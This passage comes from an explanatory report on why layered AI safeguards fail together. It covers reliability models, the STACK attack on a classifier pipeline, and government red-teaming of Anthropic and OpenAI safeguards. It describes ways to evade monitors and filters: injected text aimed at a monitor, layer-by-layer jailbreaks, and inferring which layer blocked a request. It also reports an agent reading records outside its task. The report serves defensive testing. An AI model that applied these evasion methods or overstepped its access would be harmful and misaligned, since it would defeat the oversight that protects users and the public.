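or 5%. Simple multiplication predicts that both will miss 0.25% of attacks. The correct figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 = 0.0169$$

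or 1.69%, nearly seven times as many. Dividing 1.69% by 5% gives layer 2's conditional failure rate, which is about 34%. The same layer that catches 19 attacks out of 20 in a test of its own lets through a third of what reaches it from layer 1.

Layer 2 is as strong as before, but it receives a harder mix of attacks because layer 1 removes almost all the easy ones. Hard attacks make up 10% of those that reach layer 1 but 82% of those that reach layer 2. A third layer of the same kind would receive almost only hard attacks and would miss about 41% of them. Together the three layers would let through 0.69% of attacks, about 55 times the one in 8,000 expected from simply multiplying their overall miss rates.

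This error can occur even when the miss rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee point out that rare failures can still be strongly linked, because the link depends on how much inputs vary in difficulty. In their example, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. With five versions and a majority vote, assuming independence predicted an improvement of more than five orders of magnitude, but their model predicted about two. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions in their model, compared with five under independence. These figures are illustrative, because they had no data on how difficulty really varies and chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them.

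Voting systems also differ from layered safeguards. Once most versions are likely to get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With layered safeguards, an attack has to pass every layer, so an extra one can't make things worse unless it interferes with the others. But it may add little, and no number of similar layers will stop an attack that they all miss every time.

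Attackers also choose what they send, whereas Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random. Some security specialists reject probabilities for this reason. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer that probabilities still apply because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the system's owner is uncertain about the attacker. They accept that the pattern of intrusions changes once somebody discovers a hole, because intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it.

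If attackers in the worked example learned which attacks were hard to stop, they would send only those. Each layer would then miss 41% of attacks and both would miss about 17%, ten times the earlier figure, even though neither safeguard had changed. The joint failure rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the layers, and that mix is likely to get worse after release.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

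Eckhardt and Lee's result was theoretical, but *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

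They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about 126 tests, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed.

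The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. To find out whether three points lay on a straight line, some programs calculated the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The first program's conditional failure rate, given that the second had failed, was therefore 100%, while the second's, given that the first had failed, was 16%. Safeguards' failures can overlap just as unevenly, so a layer's conditional failure rate may change if the developer reorders the layers.

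Similar backgrounds can't easily explain the result, because Knight and Leveson found all the common faults at both universities in their preliminary analysis. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes but miss the common ones.

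Knight and Leveson drew cautious conclusions from their experiment, whose programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and covered a single application. They said the result did not show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

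Littlewood and colleagues also report from the same data that systems made of three of the programs, with a two-out-of-three vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The equivalent lesson for AI safeguards would be that a second layer usually helps, but the developer has to measure the combination to find out how much, because the benefit can't be calculated from the two layers' separate miss rates.

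### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams have to use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty, and the formula becomes

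$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance of the two difficulties is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both layers, and negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, Littlewood and Miller concluded that deliberately different versions could in theory do better than independent ones.

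Suppose that 10% of attacks are hard for layer A only and another 10% are hard for layer B only. As before, a layer misses 41% of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 5% of attacks overall, but only 0.09% get past both, compared with 0.25% for independent layers and 1.69% for layers with identical weaknesses. Testing one layer at a time would not reveal these differences.

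Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to pursue such differences. Designers can keep the teams apart, which gives independence at best and usually less. They can require different methods, as Airbus did for the A320's flight-control software. Or, if they know enough about how each defence fails, they can make each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. For the office assistant, that might mean backing up a filter that judges the meaning of a message with a fixed rule against sending attachments to new addresses. An attacker can fool the filter with a plausible story, but the rule applies whatever the message says.

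Another option is to vary the input instead of the layer. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment on the Knight and Leveson programs in which programs that failed were rerun on a slightly different input. The probability that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A developer could have a classifier score both a message and its paraphrase. This would help against attacks that depend on exact wording but do little against those that depend on a deceptive situation.

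Keeping teams apart can also make some errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and it considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. The same concern applies to a developer that separates the people who build its classifiers from those who build its monitors. The two groups may avoid copying each other's blind spots, but they may also miss an attack that each thinks is the other's job.

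Whichever approach a developer takes, they should demonstrate that their safeguards fail independently rather than assume it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Few AI safeguards are close to that reliable, so their joint failures are easier to observe.

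### A disabled layer and a defeated layer

When testers switch layer 1 off, layer 2 receives every attack in the test, both easy and hard. In the example with identical weaknesses, it would miss 5% of them. If testers leave layer 1 on, layer 2 receives only the attacks that get past layer 1, and it misses 34% of those. A report that gave only the 5% figure would make the system look much safer than it is.

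The gap comes from what a failure reveals. Somebody who turns layer 1 off learns nothing about the attacks that follow. When an attack gets past a working layer, that is evidence that the attack is a hard one. Littlewood and colleagues express the conditional failure rate in these terms:

$$P(F_2 \mid F_1) = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

The mean, $E[\theta]$, is the rate with layer 1 switched off, and the fraction is the increase in that rate for attacks that have beaten layer 1. In the example, the mean is 5% and the fraction adds 28.8 percentage points.

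Switching a layer off can also make the next layer look worse than it is. In the example with opposite weaknesses, layer 2 misses 5% of all attacks but only 1.8% of those that pass layer 1. A disguise that fools a filter for harmful words, for example, might stand out to one that looks for unusual formatting.

A good test of layer 2 measures both the rate with layer 1 off and the rate among attacks that survive layer 1, because each applies to a real kind of failure. The first applies if a faulty update disables the incoming filter overnight, since layer 2 then faces whatever attacks happened to be sent that night. The second applies if someone has found a way through the filter.

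To measure the rate among survivors, testers run many varied attacks against layer 1 and keep those that get through. They then run these survivors against layer 2, several times each if the layer's answers vary. Each change to layer 1 makes the survivors out of date, so testers need to collect new ones. Survivors are also scarce. If layer 1 misses 5% of attacks, 1,000 attacks yield only about 50. How many a test needs is discussed in the comparison with end-to-end testing.

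Testing layer 2 on attacks that got past layer 1 may still make layer 2 look stronger than it is, because the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat only layer 1, whereas a real attacker would try to beat both. After the first run, the testers should rewrite the attacks that layer 2 caught so that they evade it, then check that the new versions still get past layer 1.

### How AI safeguards come to fail together

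Safeguards can fail together when they share a base model or training data. A developer can conveniently build a classifier by taking a language model it already has and training it further to score messages. If the assistant comes from the same model, the two may share weaknesses. For example, a request in a language that the base model handles poorly could get past both the assistant's refusal training and the classifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a similar risk in world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They warn that a system that both chooses actions and scores them can suffer common-mode failure through shared representations and data. They add that a model's value as an evaluator depends partly on whether it is independent enough of the system it evaluates.

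Classifiers built on different base models can still share training data. If both were trained on the same collection of known jailbreaks, both may miss a kind that the collection lacks. Sharing tests can have the same effect. Knight and Leveson gave each program its own set of acceptance tests, because a single set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. A developer that fixes every layer using one set of red-team attacks strengthens each one but may leave them all with the same gaps. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for conventional programs, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

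*Reliance on another layer's verdict.* Checking every message thoroughly takes time and money, so a developer may let a later layer skip work that an earlier one appears to have done. For example, the office assistant's outbound filter might check replies only briefly when the incoming filter has marked the conversation as safe. If the incoming filter wrongly marks a hostile email as safe, the assistant's reply also gets a weaker check. A diagram of the system would show two filters but might not show that one relies on the other. Testers can look for this reliance by attaching a false "safe" label to a hostile message and seeing whether later layers examine it less closely.

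Many monitors are language models that read a record of what an agent has seen and done. If the record includes the hostile email, the attacker can write one passage for the assistant and another for the monitor, perhaps claiming that the company's security team has authorised the transfer. Attackers can get text in front of an assistant. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A monitor that sees only the assistant's actions, such as the recipient and size of each attachment, gives the attacker much less opportunity to persuade it. But it also has less information for telling a legitimate transfer from a theft, so a developer may want one monitor of each kind.

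Layered safeguards can fail together when they share credentials. An agent, the system that logs its actions and the tool that suspends it may all run under one service account because that was easier to set up. An attacker who takes control of the agent and finds the account's password could then read the payroll file, delete the log of that access and disable the suspension tool. Each safeguard may have passed its own test, so to find this weakness, testers need to start with the agent's credentials and try them on every other layer.

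A monitor's alert is useful only if someone reads it and responds. If the same overworked person receives the alerts from every layer, the layers share a weak point. A failure in one layer can also bury the alerts from others. Suppose a broken incoming filter lets through a thousand crude attacks, and the permissions block and report each one. A serious alert about the outbound filter might then sit unread among a thousand minor ones. The failure rate for monitoring should therefore count every attack that did harm before anyone intervened, including those the monitor detected.

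### Telling shared weaknesses from cascades

These mechanisms work in two ways. In a *common-cause failure*, several layers fail through one shared weakness, such as a gap in their training data. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one layer makes later ones more likely to fail, as when a filter's mistaken label causes the next filter to skip a check. Eckhardt and Lee's model contains no cascades, because what happens at one layer on a given attack has no effect on the other. The two layers still fail together far more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

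The term "cascade" is often used more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines a "cross-layer cascade" as a failure that starts in one layer of a system and spreads to others through the connections between them. These layers are parts of the system, such as its data, memory and tools, rather than safeguards. In one example, a poisoned document leads to an action. The safeguards along the way may have failed separately, without any of them weakening the next. To call this a cascade of safeguards, we would need evidence that an earlier failure changed how a later safeguard behaved.

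Some mechanisms can produce either a common-cause failure or a cascade. A hostile email with one passage for the assistant and another for the monitor is a common cause because the same text attacks both. If the hijacked assistant instead writes its own reassuring note to the monitor, the failure is a cascade. An attacker who steals a password that opens two layers exploits a common cause, while one who breaks out of the sandbox and then finds the monitor's password starts a cascade.

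Testers can't tell from a conditional failure rate whether two layers share weaknesses or one relies on the other's labels. In one system, every attack is equally difficult and each layer misses 5% of the attacks it checks, but layer 2 saves time by skipping a random 30% of the messages that layer 1 has labelled safe. Layer 1 labels every attack it misses as safe, so layer 2 skips 30% of those attacks and misses 5% of the other 70%, for a total of 33.5%. This is almost exactly the rate for the system in which both layers have identical weaknesses. To tell the systems apart, testers can take the attacks that passed layer 1, remove the labels and run them through layer 2 again.

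| What layer 2 receives | Misses with shared weaknesses | Misses when layer 2 relies on labels |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, with layer 1 off | 5% | 5% |
| Attacks that passed layer 1, with any labels intact | 34% | 33.5% |
| The same attacks, with any labels removed | 34% | 5% |

This assumes that layer 2 fully checks unlabelled messages. Some software treats a missing label as a safe one. In that case, switching off layer 1 would also disable part of layer 2, and the effect would appear in the first row.

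The two systems need different repairs. In the system with shared weaknesses, removing the labels wouldn't help, and the developer needs a second layer that works differently. In the other system, even a better classifier would have the same shortcut and skip the same 30% of messages, so the developer should make layer 2 check every message. That lowers the layer's conditional failure rate to 5%.

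## What has testing filters layer by layer found?

According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), researchers normally evaluate each language-model safeguard on its own, while practical guides recommend stacking safeguards on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a whole stack by building one and attacking it. Most of them work at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, or at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which funded the research. The paper later appeared at AAAI, a large academic AI conference. It concerns misuse, so the attacker is the user.

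### A pipeline built to be attacked

The system, which they call a pipeline, had three layers. An input classifier read the user's request, a language model answered it, and an output classifier read the answer. Each classifier gave its text a score between 0 and 1. If $q$ is the request and $m(q)$ is the model's answer, the user received the answer only if

$$f_{in}(q) < t_{in} \quad \text{and} \quad f_{out}(m(q)) < t_{out}$$

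where each $f$ is a classifier's score and each $t$ is the threshold at which that classifier starts to block. The model was Qwen3-14B, a freely downloadable model with 14 billion parameters. Both classifiers had to be smaller than the model they guarded, since a company would want its filters to be fast and cheap.

McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each pipeline's thresholds until it refused 15% of a set of harmless requests, so that no pipeline could look strong just by refusing more. They consider that rate too high for most real products, so the test favoured the defender. The advantage may be smaller than the 15% rate suggests, because the harmless set included questions that models often refuse by mistake, and a pipeline would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

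As a precaution against common-cause failure, the output classifier saw only the answer and not the request, so text that had fooled the input classifier could not reach the output classifier directly.

The strongest pipeline used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, for both classifiers, with written instructions and a few examples. Using the same model for both could make them fail for the same reason. The pipeline did better than ShieldGemma, a specialised safety classifier that Google had trained from Gemma 2.

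### Three grades of access

How hard a pipeline is to beat depends on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the pipeline's components.

| Access | What the attacker can do | When it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Run the model and each classifier individually | The provider also offers its filter as a separate service, or the attacker has a similar system of his own |
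| Semi-separable | Send requests only to the whole system, but find out which layer blocked them | Refusals from different layers have different wording or arrive at different speeds |
| Inseparable | Send requests to the whole system and learn only whether they worked | The provider makes every refusal look the same |

Full separable access is unrealistic taken literally, because someone who could run the model without its filters would not need to defeat them. McKenzie and colleagues include it because attackers may have this access to a similar system and use it to prepare.

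They also distinguish *black-box* access, in which the attacker sees only whether a classifier accepted or rejected a text, from *white-box* access, in which the attacker sees the classifier's internal workings, including its scores. They call each combination a threat model. Semi-separable access matches one of the footholds described earlier, in which the attacker can see which layer blocked a request.

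### From 0% to 71%

The main test set, ClearHarm, contains requests for help causing harm with weapons. These requests were chosen because they have no plausible innocent use. A separate language model scored the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got full marks for being both specific and convincing.

McKenzie and colleagues first tried three published attacks that work against language models in general. None succeeded on any ClearHarm request against the Gemma 2 pipeline, so a developer who stopped testing there would have reported an attack success rate of 0%.

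They then developed an attack specifically for this pipeline, working on one layer at a time and combining the results. With black-box, semi-separable access, it succeeded on 71% of the requests. A request counted as a success if any of 40 attempts worked, so the rate per attempt would be lower. The 71% is also the best result from four versions of the attack, and the others did worse even though their parts had each worked well separately. Reporting the best result is reasonable because a real attacker would also use the best version, but a typical attempt to build such an attack would not reach 71%.

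The safeguards were identical in both tests, so the difference came from the attacks, which is consistent with the probability chain in the previous section. Renting the computing needed to develop the attack would have cost about $1,000, not counting a considerable amount spent on finding good settings.

The two classifiers stopped few of the attacks designed to beat them, but they still provided some protection by forcing the attacker to use a weaker attack. The parts of the attack that defeated the classifiers interfered with the part aimed at the model, making the model's answers less helpful or off topic. As a result, when tested on the model without filters, the layer-by-layer attack did worse than the best general attack. Adding the filters back reduced the layer-by-layer attack's success rate only slightly.

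Testers who examined only the classifiers would have missed this drawback for the attacker and overestimated the danger. But a developer shouldn't rely on the drawback, because McKenzie and colleagues optimised the attack on each layer without much regard for the others, and they expect a version designed to reduce the interference to do better.

In another experiment, the researchers used a stand-in pipeline to develop the parts of the attack that defeat the classifiers. They had white-box access to the stand-in, whose classifiers used a different base model and simpler instructions than those in the Gemma 2 pipeline. The resulting attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline. Computing for this version cost only about $30 because the researchers could test attacks on their own classifiers.

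### The study's limits and its advice to defenders

A 14-billion-parameter model with borrowed filters is much weaker than a large company's system. McKenzie and colleagues expect the general lesson to apply to stronger pipelines but don't claim the percentages will. They also found weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by attacking components. This supports the method but doesn't provide a comparable success rate.

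The output classifier also waited for the complete answer before judging it. Many developers would rather check an answer as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait. That could show users the beginnings of harmful answers, but it would also make some attacks harder. McKenzie and colleagues say their stand-in attack would not work against a classifier that checks answers this way.

Most of McKenzie and colleagues' advice is about what attackers can learn from a refusal. Claude Opus 4's programming interface showed customers which component had blocked a request, and attackers could work out the same thing for GPT-5 by comparing its responses over several requests. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also recommend running every layer on every request,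 even after an early layer has rejected it, so that attackers can't identify that layer from a quick refusal. This requires extra computing on each blocked request.

To make attacks developed on a stand-in classifier less likely to work, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to publish their classifiers or closely related models. They also advise making the classifiers differ from any model an attacker could obtain, which a developer could do by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished base model. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, their summary for a general audience, adds that developers need to test layered systems with attacks designed to get past several layers.

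### What Anthropic gave government testers

Government testers have had far more access to commercial systems than McKenzie and colleagues assumed for their attacker. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both examined several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

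Anthropic gave the testers early prototypes of the safeguards so they could find weaknesses before customers relied on them. It supplied the models in several configurations, from completely unprotected to fully protected, which let the testers develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger defences. They also received models trained to help with any request, which gave them a standard for judging how harmful a jailbroken answer was. This standard is useful because an attack can get past every filter and still produce a poor answer, as the FAR.AI result shows.

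The testers could see the classifiers' scores, and they had documentation of the architecture, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI both provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither company describes the work as assumed-breach testing, although much of it fits the definition.

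Anthropic reports weaknesses to prompt injection aimed at the classifiers, to ciphers and other encodings, and to methods of obscuring harmful text that the testers had tailored to its defences. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, one that worked across many different harmful requests.

Anthropic patched the prompt injection weaknesses, but another universal jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguards. That attack encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic concluded that the problem was the whole class of vulnerability and restructured the architecture to address it. Teaching its classifiers to recognise that one encoding would have left the testers, or anyone else, free to try a related one.

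Anthropic doesn't report attack success rates before and after the redesign, or how the new architecture performed against new attacks of the same class. Its account is good evidence that layer-by-layer access uncovers serious weaknesses, but little evidence of how strong the redesigned system was.

### Testing OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI has published more detail about individual layers. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the defences against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It also placed two automated checks around the model. A fast classifier flags text about biology, and a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, then decides whether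 the flagged text is safe to show. Staff and automated systems also look for users to ban.

The monitor examines a text only if the fast classifier labels it as being about biology. A harmful text is therefore blocked only if both checks work, so together they can't catch more than the weaker one does alone, although OpenAI calls the arrangement defence in depth.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 96.0% of biology-related content, and the monitor recognised 83.8% of harmful content in a deliberately difficult set. If those rates applied to the same texts and the errors were independent, the pair would catch

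$$0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.80$$

or about 80%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the two rates on different material. The checks also run on the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so an attacker has to escape notice more than once.

The model itself gave safe answers to 87.9% of challenging prompts that biology experts had written to defeat it. Multiplying its failure rate by the monitor's would repeat the error discussed in the previous section, because OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor misses the harmful answers the model gives. OpenAI reused both checks and their existing test scores when it released GPT-5 a month later. But GPT-5 had different refusal training, so the harmful answers that reached the monitor may have differed too.

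#### What UK AISI could see and switch off

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the access that UK AISI received from May 2025. UK AISI had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. Its testers could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its verdict. OpenAI turned off selected safeguards so that the testers could probe individual components, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers. CAISI did related work, including testing whether outsiders could hijack ChatGPT Agent.

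UK AISI began with an older OpenAI model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

The testing continued through the release of GPT-5 and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained classifiers in response to some of them. Others identified errors in how OpenAI enforced its policies or configured the product, including routes by which harmful material could enter or leave unchecked. OpenAI credits end-to-end testing with finding these routes. Testing the classifiers individually could not have found them because the material never reached a classifier.

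#### How many attacks got past everything?

OpenAI reports results for GPT-5 from several groups of testers with different access. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, collected attempts from many participants.

| Testers | Effort and access | Attacks that got past part of the system | Attacks that got past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports | None confirmed in a sample of 60 |
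| 19 biology specialists | About 380 hours through the programming interface | 46 reports, 3 with information useful for weapons | None of those 3 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours through the programming interface | Several partial vulnerabilities | One possible attack, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Prototypes, design details and the monitor's reasoning | Several jailbreaks | One |

The Gray Swan sample comes closest to measuring a conditional failure rate. OpenAI checked 60 of the reported jailbreaks against the monitor, which would have blocked 58, and judged that the other two answers were not harmful. Even with no misses in 58 cases, the monitor's true miss rate on such attacks could be about 5%, or higher because the sample came from only six groups of similar jailbreaks.

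That result may also overstate how well the monitor works. The reports concerned jailbreaks that had produced forbidden content, which may not have been designed to evade a monitor as well. UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and adapt their attacks to it. The monitor still caught most of the jailbreaks they reported, but one evaded every layer. The comparison is consistent with the FAR.AI study, but the groups also differed in skill and time, so we can't be sure that access explains the difference.

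FAR.AI's possible attack on GPT-5 produced much worse answers, which resembles the interference in FAR.AI's own pipeline. Its earlier 40-hour test of ChatGPT Agent found three attacks that got past some layers but not all. FAR.AI warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. But it thought ChatGPT Agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested similarly.

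OpenAI then tried to fix the flaws behind these numbers. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, objects that nobody knows how hard it is to find more vulnerabilities once OpenAI has fixed the ones its testers found. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's testing partly answers this. By the end of the work, it says, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

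That argument depends on account enforcement, which was off during UK AISI's tests. OpenAI tested it separately by sending two days of red-team activity through its normal review process. The active red-teamers were all queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but two days of intensive attacks are easy to notice. A patient attacker could spread the same work over months and many accounts, and OpenAI doesn't report testing that case.

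### Could an attacker manage without the access?

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the design details or protection from bans. One could therefore object that the government tests find weaknesses nobody else could. The FAR.AI study offers some evidence on whether attackers need such access.

The attack with a 71% success rate needed only yes-or-no verdicts and knowledge of which layer had blocked each request. In 2025, any customer could get that information from Claude Opus 4's interface. But an outsider would need a leak or an insider's help to get classifier scores or internal documents.

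The attack with a 33% success rate was meant to need even less access to the target. McKenzie and colleagues developed it on their own stand-in, and they describe the result as initial evidence that attackers can prepare without access to the target. The experiment didn't quite meet that condition, because they saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual classifiers to choose the best ones. An outsider who couldn't test the classifiers separately could not do this, but they argue that such an attacker could try combinations on the complete system instead.

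That would work in principle, but it would make the attack much easier to notice. The experiment produced ten candidates for each classifier, or 100 possible pairs. A clever search would not need to try them all, but each failed attempt could alert the provider. McKenzie and colleagues say an attack from a stand-in would be harder for monitoring to catch because it needs only 40 requests to the target, but searching for the right pair would add to that number.

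The 33% result therefore shows that an attacker can prepare an attack on several layers without inside access. It doesn't show how often an outsider would succeed against a commercial system with private classifiers, live checking of answers and account bans. The seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent are some evidence from a commercial product, because they worked on early versions of it after testing had begun on another model with older safeguards. However, UK AISI had inside access throughout, and both systems came from OpenAI.

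Inside access also saves time, as being given a foothold does in network testing. Testers may find in a few weeks what outsiders would eventually discover, though some of their findings will be ones that nobody without that access could make.

### Results on 2026 models

FAR.AI has since compared four newer commercial systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on attempts to find universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. The testers measured robustness by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

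According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
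| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The best commercial safeguards now resist a broad collection of known attacks, and providers differ greatly. But the testers' method was closer to the general attacks that scored 0% on FAR.AI's own pipeline than to the attack that scored 71%. The testers combined known techniques, and neither account describes developing an attack against each layer in turn. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says the testers held some attacks back.

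Expertise made a large difference even with known techniques. On Grok 4.5, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while the 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385. A more skilled attacker might also have done better against the two models that withstood the attacks.

More targeted attacks have continued to work against strong systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In an earlier talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's head, Davies (2025), said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, though his team had broken every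 system it tested.

The pattern from 2025 has therefore broadly held. General attacks increasingly fail against the strongest systems, while skilled testers who work on a particular system still get through, though with more effort. None of these 2026 accounts includes a failure rate for each layer, so they can't show whether the layers of newer systems fail more independently than before.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defence layers individually and in combination to see whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets planted in it. An output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, a combination of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour did leak secrets, but the worst leak had a severity of 0.10, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences used separately.

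Developers can't just copy that success for biological misuse. A filter that protects a planted secret can look for a known piece of text, but a filter for dangerous biology answers has to judge their meaning, because they can take countless forms. The experiment also showed that short tests can understate how often a defence leaks, and that lesson applies more widely. One of the defences leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds, as the attacks adapted to it.

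## What happens when testers assume the AI agent is already hijacked?

The filters in the previous section mostly guard against users who want something harmful from a model. An agent that reads outside material and uses tools, like the office assistant, also has to withstand attacks from strangers who write to it. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, calls a successful prompt injection of this kind *agent hijacking*. Determined testers have repeatedly defeated published defences against injection, including all 12 in a study by Nasr and colleagues that SC Media cites. Many practitioners therefore now assume the agent is already hijacked and concentrate on what it can reach.

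### A script in place of the model

Testers can simulate a hijacked agent by disconnecting the model and having a script make its decisions, using the agent's own account, tools and network connection. The script tries a fixed list of actions that the agent should never be able to complete. These actions are harmless because the files are decoys, the passwords are fake and the outside addresses belong to the testers. For each action, the testers record which control outside the model stopped it, or that none did.

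For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Outer control | Action in the script | Result if the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Open a decoy payroll file | The file system refuses |
| Limits on code execution | Run an unapproved program that only leaves a marker | No marker appears |
| Outbound network rules | Send a marker to an unapproved address | Nothing arrives |
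| Secret storage | Search everything the agent can read for a planted password | The search finds nothing |
| Human confirmation | Send an attachment to a new recipient | The message waits, and the employee sees the true recipient and file |
| Logging | All of the above | A complete record reaches a place the agent can't alter |

Testers first try the listed actions on a duplicate system with the controls off, because an action that fails without the controls can't be used to test them. They then turn on all the controls. When one blocks an action, they disable it and try the action again to test the controls behind it. Finally, they have the script do ordinary work to measure how much of it the controls block by mistake. To test the sandbox, they can start from a ready-made collection such as *SandboxEval* (2025), which includes attempts to expose sensitive information, alter files and contact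 outside systems.

A script always attempts the forbidden action, whereas a live agent may not. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model's caution can hide an ineffective control. In the study, a service holds records for many hotels. The agent names the hotel whose records it wants, and the service checks whether the user may see them. In 41 trials, the agent had a plausible pretext for reading records outside its task. It tried to do so in 26, and the service returned the records every time. Judged by outcomes alone, the system protected the records in the other 15 trials, but only because the agent did not try to read them.

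The check had not malfunctioned, because the users in question were entitled to see several hotels. If $E(p)$ is the set of hotels that user $p$ may see, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ is the records of hotel $t$, then a hijacked agent working for $p$ can reach

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

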